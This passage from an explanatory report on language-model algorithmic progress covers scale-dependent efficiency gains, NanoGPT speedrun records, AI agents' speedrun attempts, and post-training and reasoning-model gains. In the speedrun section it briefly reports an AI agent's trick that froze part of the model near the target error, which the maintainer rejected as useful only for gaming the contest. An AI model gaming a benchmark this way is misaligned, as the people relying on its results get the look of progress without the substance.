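On logarithmic axes both are straight lines, and the Transformer's is steeper. The two error levels above, 5.3 and 4.4, correspond to R = 3.4 and R = 2.5. To get from one to the other, each design needs its compute to grow by a factor of (3.4 / 2.5)^(1/b), where b is its exponent:

Transformer: 1.36^(1/0.093) ≈ 27

LSTM: 1.36^(1/0.067) ≈ 98

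The Transformer's lead therefore grows by a factor of 98 / 27, or about 3.6, which takes it from 7.9× to roughly 29×. Solving for the gain g at any level of compute gives

g = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k × C^0.39

where k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies its lead over the LSTM by about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the lead would never change. That is nearly the case for the Retro and modern Transformers, whose exponents are 0.089 and 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes made since 2017 as scale-invariant.

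The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with 4.1× more compute each year and never changes the method. The models' efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with the ordinary Transformer shows that the developer's method hasn't improved.

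### Balancing model size against data

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to divide training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow about equally, a recipe known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to demonstrate it. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's recipe would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, while one following Chinchilla would increase both roughly tenfold. Later researchers traced the discrepancy partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments.

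Gundlach and colleagues took the published Chinchilla formula as correct and used it to calculate how much compute Kaplan's older recipe wastes, without running this comparison themselves. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3×10^22 and 18× at 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

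### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

Notable models of 2023 used around 1.3×10^22 FLOP on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues follow. They extended their curves to that level and combined the results:

| Change | Gain | Share of the doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
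| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed progress on a log scale. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year and is a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000×. Better data and tokenizers, which the total excludes, may explain some of the gap. So may many small improvements or an error in the slopes.

An error in the slopes is a serious possibility because the extrapolation is so long. The LSTM runs stop near 10^17 FLOP, and the total applies to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Even the 29× seems to involve some extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need almost 10^18 FLOP to reach that error. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The total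 has also changed between versions of the paper, and the abstract they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 gave 6,930×.

The LSTM baseline is also questionable, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs. A well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. Epoch AI considers the evidence for scale dependence substantial but warns against relying too much on one paper, and notes that scale dependence may vary with scale. Earlier results conflict on whether the choice of design changes the exponent. Some studies found almost no difference between designs, while one on speech found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

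The share of progress that depends on scale could also be higher than 88%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimated a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×. Some other improvements help less as compute grows. A paper on data filtering found that removing poor text helps small training runs, but with enough compute it is best to filter nothing.

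The evidence for a difference in slope is therefore much stronger than the evidence for 3,360×. The lead grows within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and the scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in all their sensitivity checks.

### Gains that appear at small scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided improvements into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones and asked whether progress would continue if computing power were frozen. From published results, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent changes were smaller, at about 1.7× each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization.

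They then trained a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each, and compared how quickly different versions reached the same error. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
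| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention stores fewer intermediate results, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one, as expected of compute-dependent changes. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a freeze would slow progress but not stop it, because the compute-independent changes help even small models.

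That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments support it only weakly. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep falling. The results for the larger model also appear inconsistent. Sparse attention ended with a lower error than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which should mean a gain above 1 under the paper's definition.

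FlashAttention rearranges how the chip moves data during attention. This cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but left the number of operations almost unchanged, so counting FLOP alone can miss this kind of gain. For a developer short of chips, the speedup has the same effect as having 50% more of them.

### How much has improved since the Transformer?

If the Transformer was the one great gain, later progress may have been modest. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that changes to the core learning method have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies mainly on figures from Gundlach and colleagues, which he raises to account for mixture-of-experts refinements and newer techniques that they did not test. Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, says he has no experience training language models and wrote the post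 quickly.

He treats other improvements separately. Better data has clearly helped, and techniques that let models handle long texts also matter, but he can't say how much either contributes. Gains from engineering for particular chips are limited, since no one can use more than 100% of a chip. He thinks post-training mostly gives models new abilities, which an efficiency figure doesn't describe well.

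As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop. He suggests 6× might come from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. This split is a guess, but it shows that his account could be right. If the split is right, only the hardware factor depends directly on better chips, and data has contributed more than the learning methods that ablations usually test.

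A commenter on Byrnes's first version cited data from open models. Recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot use many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and the commenter credited one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a gain of about 2× by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper covers only the period to mid-2023 because it was meant to explain the estimate of 22,000×. Byrnes then raised his own figure from 3–5× to 10×, although the two figures have slightly different starting points.

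The commenter also compared model families that used neither distillation nor data aimed at benchmarks. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two open families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. He took this as evidence of a large gain from unpublished methods. Byrnes thought better data explained the gap equally well, since Gopher's developers had about twenty times as much text from books. The comparison is awkward evidence of progress for either side, because the more efficient model is the older one.

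The two agreed more closely about engineering. Large training runs reportedly achieved 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and around 40% in 2024. Engineers have worked hard to keep that share steady as clusters grew and communication between chips became more difficult. If clusters stopped growing, engineers could put some of this effort into raising the share, but even going from 40% to 100% would make training only 2.5 times faster.

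Another commenter questioned whether scale dependence can explain away the older estimate. The data used for that estimate include many Transformers from different years with similar training compute. If the later ones were no better than the earlier ones, the fit should have shown little progress after 2018, but it showed no slowdown. The objection is reasonable, but compute rose so steadily with date in those data that the fit can't separate their effects well.

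### What a chip freeze would remove

Scaling up Transformers without changing the method gives the clearest example of an efficiency gain that would end when training runs stopped growing. Measured against the LSTM, a developer who does this increases effective compute by about 6.7× a year, the product of 4.1× growth in physical compute and a 1.63× gain in efficiency. A statistical study would attribute the 1.63× to algorithms. On a fixed stock of chips, both factors fall to 1, so the developer keeps the Transformer's existing lead but can't increase it.

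Forethought's essay calculates the difference over a longer period, using the first version of the Gundlach paper, whose totals were higher. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× as training compute grew, but it would have risen only 155× if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even at the slower rate, almost all of the progress came from the Transformer.

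A freeze could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent improvement may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers reject it. The mistake in Kaplan's recipe probably lasted until 2022 because it did little harm until training runs became very large. This would be a worse problem for a small laboratory than for a company that already has enough chips to test ideas near the scale of its best models.

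Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make progress after a freeze faster than the historical record suggests. If each level of compute makes different improvements worthwhile, researchers working at 10^27 FLOP may have many options that nobody could have used at 10^18. The history of small models would then be a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. No one has measured how many such improvements exist.

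### Comparing methods at constant compute

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates measured progress but thinks the effect is small in the figures that matter most. He guesses that AI companies compare their new methods with those from the previous year or even the previous few months, rather than with the LSTM. Last year's methods already include the Transformer, so its growing lead over older designs doesn't affect the comparison.

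He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model:

measured gain = 10^26 / (3×10^25) ≈ 3.3×

Part of this could come from the larger training run. To remove that part, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match it, then

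gain at constant compute = (2.5×10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5×

In this example, about three-quarters of the measured progress, counted in doublings, would survive a freeze. The slopes from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the example's numbers are not too favourable. Even if the 2026 methods had the same advantage in slope over the 2025 methods as the Transformer has over the LSTM, tripling the compute would inflate the measured gain by only about 1.5×. A company facing a freeze might even gain more than 2.5×, because it would choose methods that work best at 10^25 FLOP instead of methods meant for larger runs.

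Davidson's argument helps less with the public estimates, many of which compare models several years apart. It also depends on his guess about how companies measure progress. And it doesn't account for the possibility that researchers with fewer chips for experiments might have found fewer new methods.

### The measurements that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the comparison Davidson describes, with real numbers. A company would train models with each year's methods at several matched levels of compute, up to the size of its recent flagship models, and publish the curves. If each year's gain were about the same at every level, a compute freeze would leave most of that gain intact. If the gain were much smaller in smaller runs, estimates made while compute was growing would need a large downward correction. Repeating the runs with the data held fixed would separate gains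 from better data from gains from better learning methods. Epoch AI also wants to know how progress changes when researchers are short of compute, which comparing finished methods can't show.

Companies that fit scaling curves before their largest training runs probably have much of this information already. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the case for making it public in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

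In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their data on pre-training error, the error a model reaches before post-training. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this error, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Jared Kaplan, whose earlier training recipe Chinchilla replaced, then published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

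A curve of error against date can't separate better methods from larger training runs, though. Separating them requires knowing how much compute was used for each point, and Anthropic has given only a rough upper limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Pre-training error also misses the gains from post-training, as do the ablations in this section. In the same report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical pre-training errors of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined index of capability and o1 scored 142.5.

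## Speed records on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, shows how much better methods can speed up training on fixed hardware. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a set error in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Records come with their code and usually their training logs, so anyone can see what changed. Between May 2024 and June 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds.

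### The rules and the records

The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. It trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Its error on other text from the same collection was 3.28, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 7×10^18 FLOP, and Grok 4 took nearly 70 million times as much.

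The rules of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) allow almost any change to the model, the optimizer or the code, but entrants can't change the training text or how it is cut into tokens. The records therefore exclude any gain from better data or tokenizers. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, someone finished in 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, and Jordan listed the run separately. The contest also stops before post-training would begin. Results vary from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average error meets the target.

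| Date | Minutes | Speedup so far | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 | 1× | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.4× | Rotary position encoding, tuned learning rate |
| October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.8× | Muon optimizer |
| October 2024 | 15.2 | 3.0× | New activation function and normalization |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | 8.9× | FlexAttention |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | 15× | Several small changes |
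| October 2025 | 2.33 | 19× | Many small changes since July |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 31× | 77th record |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | 33× | Gates on attention heads |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | 35× | Found by an automated research system |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and has fallen in small steps since. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students in a Yale class cut the record by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. They added an adjustable gate to the attention heads, which let them drop 30 training steps.

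### How Muon and FlexAttention saved time

Most of a model's parameters are in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and the optimizer computes a matching grid of corrections for each matrix. The common optimizer Adam rescales each correction separately, while Muon treats the grid as a whole.

Mathematically, any such grid is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength, or singular value. A few patterns are often much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the model mainly along those few. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weak patterns. It averages the recent corrections, scales the grid so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies the same formula to the grid five times. The effect on each strength s is

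s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A singular value that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77, so a fivefold difference shrinks to about 7%. Calculating the singular values exactly would make it possible to set them all equal, but Jordan says that would be too slow to be useful. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

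Muon cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Jordan estimates that a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. The overhead was larger at first. Dividing Muon's extra work among the eight chips later cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

FlexAttention cut the record by a larger share, 30%, with less original research. Until November 2024, the program split the text into stretches of 1,024 tokens and compared each token with every earlier one in its stretch. FlexAttention, a new function in the PyTorch programming library, lets a programmer specify which tokens to compare and skips the rest efficiently. An entrant used it to switch to stretches of about 64,000 tokens, which cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Five days later, another entrant cut the time by a further 7% by comparing each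 token with only the nearest earlier ones at first and widening that window during training.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

A training run can finish sooner because it needs fewer operations or because the chips perform them faster. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, had AI models estimate the training FLOP behind each record from the published logs. Nearly all the time saved came from fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed a speedup of only about 1.1× over the whole contest.

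Jordan's own figures are consistent with this. By early 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, about one-fourteenth of the baseline's, and was 15 times as fast. The 1.1× gain in tokens processed per second must be a net figure. Upgrading PyTorch made training 1.09× as fast without changing the model, and storing intermediate results in a 16-bit format gave another 1.05×. Other changes, such as the extra work for Muon, presumably offset part of these gains.

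Karpathy's baseline was already efficient software, which also left less to gain from engineering. Gundlach estimates that such engineering cut the cost of training GPT-2 by a little more than half from 2019 to 2024, though his inputs are rough enough that the true gain could be negligible. He adds that much of this engineering matters because it makes larger models possible, a benefit that a contest with one small model can't measure.

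A 35-fold speedup in two years is almost 6× a year, but this greatly overstates the rate at which people were inventing better methods. Many early records applied techniques that others had published since GPT-2. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. A 28-fold reduction in operations gives

28^(1/7) ≈ 1.6× a year

Whitfill reached a similar rate in a separate analysis. The speedrun rate is also almost the same as the 1.58× a year that Gundlach derives from his group's rebuilt training methods for runs of about 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. He calls the match suspiciously close, and part of it seems to be luck. From 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the rebuilt methods improved 2.85×, while improvement at the speedrun rate would have been 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that his group's experiments missed some inventions and that some speedrun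 gains come from fitting the benchmark. He also estimates that including better data and better use of it would raise the speedrun rate to around 2.2× a year.

### Where the ideas came from

The contest fixed the hardware, but it is an imperfect model of progress after a chip freeze because entrants could use anything that researchers elsewhere discovered, often with far more chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI coding tool. The 31× speedup was roughly the product of 6.7× from ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× from adaptations of existing work, and 1.6× from ideas invented in the contest. Muon's first record accounts for about 1.26× of the 1.6×, which leaves roughly 1.3× for all the other inventions.

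Only one of the first 20 records introduced an original idea (Muon), compared with a third of later records. From early 2025 to June 2026, after entrants had caught up with most published methods, the record time fell by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.9× a year. This is probably the contest's best evidence about progress on fixed hardware, although outside ideas still contributed.

The published records leave out failed attempts, so they understate the research effort. METR (2026) interviewed two people who had set 25 records between them, and both had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One spent about 20 hours looking for the idea behind a 0.7% improvement. Using the interviews and an AI model's estimates for other records, METR estimates that a 1% speedup takes very roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500. That figure stayed about constant while the record fell from 3 minutes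 to 1.5, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

The two entrants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. That is encouraging for a developer with few chips. But a speedrun test takes a couple of minutes, while METR notes that measuring how a training method affects a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute.

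### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

Jordan concedes that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. His example is softcapping, which limits how extreme a model's next-token scores can be. To test the others, he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the methods of October 2024. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5× gain, while the same methods had made the small model about 3.5 times as fast to train. The two measures aren't quite the same, but Gundlach also finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger for the small model.

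The methods also help on tasks other than predicting FineWeb text. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the improvements that let nanochat match GPT-2 cheaply on a set of 22 tests. Muon has also carried over to frontier-scale models. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is still only 12 times the size of the contest's model. Gundlach sees no strong scale dependence in the speedrun, but the contest is poorly suited to detecting it, because a method that helped only in large runs would never set a record. Some entries may also be hacks that work at only one size, such as a learning rate tuned for a two-minute run. The contest results could therefore overstate or understate what the same effort would achieve on large models.

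### AI agents in the speedrun

The speedrun is a convenient test of whether AI can do AI research because runs are quick and the score is clear. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code for an earlier record and asked them to reproduce the next one, in 19 separate tasks. The agents mostly struggled, even with detailed hints, some of which included pseudocode for the change.

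By April 2026, METR counted four official records that credited both an AI system and a human. *Aster* (2026) reports one of them, a reduction from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds through more efficient memory access. Another system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which human entrants had missed for months. METR classed none of the four as a deep idea but noted that they looked much like recent human records. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how an AI system from the company cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June. The system proposes an idea, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next idea.

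METR then ran six models as agents to improve on the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models found no speedup that was confirmed on retesting. METR estimates that a person would have needed about $2,500 to $4,000 to match these gains. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of the speedup was worth keeping. One rejected trick froze part of the model once its error came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time in this contest but would be of little use elsewhere.

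Newer models have done much better on a separate track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models, which worked without internet access for up to about eight days. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. Fewer steps don't always mean less compute, since an optimizer can do more work in each step.

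Agents have used far more compute than human entrants. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost, which METR attributes partly to its own inefficient setup. For Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks and used roughly 14,000 H200 chip-hours, or 73 days on an eight-chip machine. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, partly with methods that human entrants had just published. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

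A developer short of chips may therefore gain less from AI research agents than the records suggest, unless the agents learn to choose experiments better. There is some evidence that they are learning. In the August runs, most models found similar ideas, and the best models stood out for how they tested those ideas. They checked borderline results with three runs and ran a full set of eight only when the result looked promising. Some also noticed that comparing two methods from the same random starting point removes most of the noise, which let them detect smaller improvements with the same compute.

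## Before-and-after tests of data and post-training

The speedrun records leave out better data and post-training, two of the main ways developers improve models. Researchers have measured both with before-and-after tests. They take one model or training recipe, change only the data or add one post-training technique, and estimate how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement. The two versions use nearly the same training compute, so the gain doesn't come from a larger training run. However, many of the techniques need extra compute at inference, which is also scarce for a developer short of chips.

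### Converting an improvement into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculated compute-equivalent gains for techniques that developers add after pre-training. They used scores from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. Those papers often covered only a few model sizes, so in many cases they could give only a lower bound on the gain.

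One of their examples is verification, which OpenAI researchers tested in 2021 on mathematical word problems. A GPT-3 model attempted 7,500 training problems 100 times each, and the researchers trained a copy of it to predict which solutions were correct. For each test problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one that the copy rated highest. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a verifier outscored the version with 175 billion parameters and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size:

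gain > 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26

The solutions averaged about 200 tokens, so training the verifier took very little compute compared with pre-training:

(7,500 × 100 × 200) / (300 × 10^9) = 0.05%

But answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system generated 100 solutions and then rated each one. This is worthwhile for a few hard problems but very inefficient for a busy public service.

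Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave gains above 5×, and some gave more than 20×. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training compute. They sorted the techniques into five categories:

| Category | Example | Gain | Extra training compute | Inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other programs | Over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
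| Prompting | Chain of thought, which shows the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has a model try, test and revise many partial solutions | Over 10× on a programming test | None | 80× |
| Selecting among answers | Verification | Over 26× on word problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5× in science, over 67× in hard mathematics | 10% | 1× |

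These figures describe the models of 2020 to 2023. Developers have since made several of these techniques standard, so a current model already includes their gains. The figures also can't simply be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further technique adds less on the same task, though they had too little data to test this. Some gains come only once. For example, after a developer samples many answers from a model and submits the most common one, there may not be a much better way to choose.

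A large gain can also mean that extra pre-training does little to improve scores on a particular test. For cleaned data combined with voting among answers, a formula fitted to one mathematics benchmark put the gain at 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues did not believe. Their chain-of-thought estimate compares models from a family whose largest model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. A different set of models gave smaller gains. The gains are also often limited to certain tasks. For example, access to a translation program did not improve Toolformer's translations.

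Larger models often benefit more from post-training techniques. Chain of thought helped the largest models most, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. If that pattern continues, some future post-training techniques will work only on models larger than a developer with a fixed stock of chips can train.

### The gain from reasoning models

The biggest post-training change since that survey is the reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in September 2024.

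In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the effective-compute gain from reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models from their pre-training compute. They found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9×. They did the same for two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition, and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value around 10×, and the OpenAI estimates were broadly similar. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

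Much of the 10× came from longer answers. Even with extended reasoning turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning extended reasoning on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the two settings and attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the extended reasoning, or roughly 3× each if the total is 10×.

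About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed almost no improvement. Reasoning models were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing a photograph's location. Ho and Berg think the most likely reason is that developers can check a mathematical answer automatically but can't easily check a story. Most benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of ordinary work that gained nothing could be well above 10%. Ho and Berg also had to rely partly on guesswork to identify which older model each reasoning model started from.

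### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test how performance depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how many of 1,000 unseen problems it solved. Its score followed an S-shaped curve:

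R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C. A is the ceiling, M is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the best recipe. At that value, a run with three times M achieves 90% of the possible gain, and a run with ten times M achieves 99%. Beyond that point, more chips hardly help unless the developer changes the model or the recipe.

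Some improvements in method let a model reach the same ceiling with less compute. For example, Khatri and colleagues reduced idle time by letting some chips keep generating answers while others updated the model. Halving M halves the compute needed to reach any given score, which is an ordinary compute-equivalent gain of 2×.

Other improvements raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The old recipe could never reach a score of 0.55, so at that score the change would give a developer with few chips something that no amount of extra compute could. But in the final recipe, which combined many changes, undoing this one made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

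Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, but both slowed early progress. A developer with only enough compute for short runs might therefore reject them, a danger that Gundlach and colleagues also describe for pre-training. But a curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, even in a run of 100,000 chip-hours, so a developer can abandon a poor recipe without completing the run.

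The choice of starting model also matters. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to pre-train either model.

### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

Early reasoning models improved quickly with little extra compute because developers had used so little reinforcement learning before. Toby Ord's example in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), based on OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, assumes that ten times as much reinforcement learning raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. He estimates that this helped about as much as letting the older model write three times as many tokens per answer. For a company with many users, 9% more training compute costs much less than tripling the tokens in every answer.

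The cost changes once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4 in July 2025. Another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute by

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

Ord also compared the slopes in OpenAI's published charts and concluded that reinforcement-learning compute must grow 10,000× to give the same improvement as 100× more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions this estimate because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Methods have also probably improved since o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues found that the curve for the best recipe they compared was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, a common older method. The exact trade-off between the two kinds of compute is therefore very uncertain.

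There is less doubt that reinforcement-learning compute had to stop growing so quickly. It was growing about tenfold every few months, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that this must slow to the growth rate of total training compute, about 4× a year, once reinforcement learning makes up much of the total. If total training compute stopped growing, a developer could expand reinforcement learning only by cutting pre-training.

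Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They used chess because experiments need little compute and a program can check every move. They pre-trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. With small compute budgets, it was best to use nearly everything for pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million parameters. A theoretical paper, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), finds that this share eventually falls again and that pre-training always keeps the largest part.

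In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. So it mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already sometimes solve, although on some hard puzzles it led them to correct moves they had almost never made before. More reliable models still save compute, because users need fewer attempts.

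### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the new post-training methods. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

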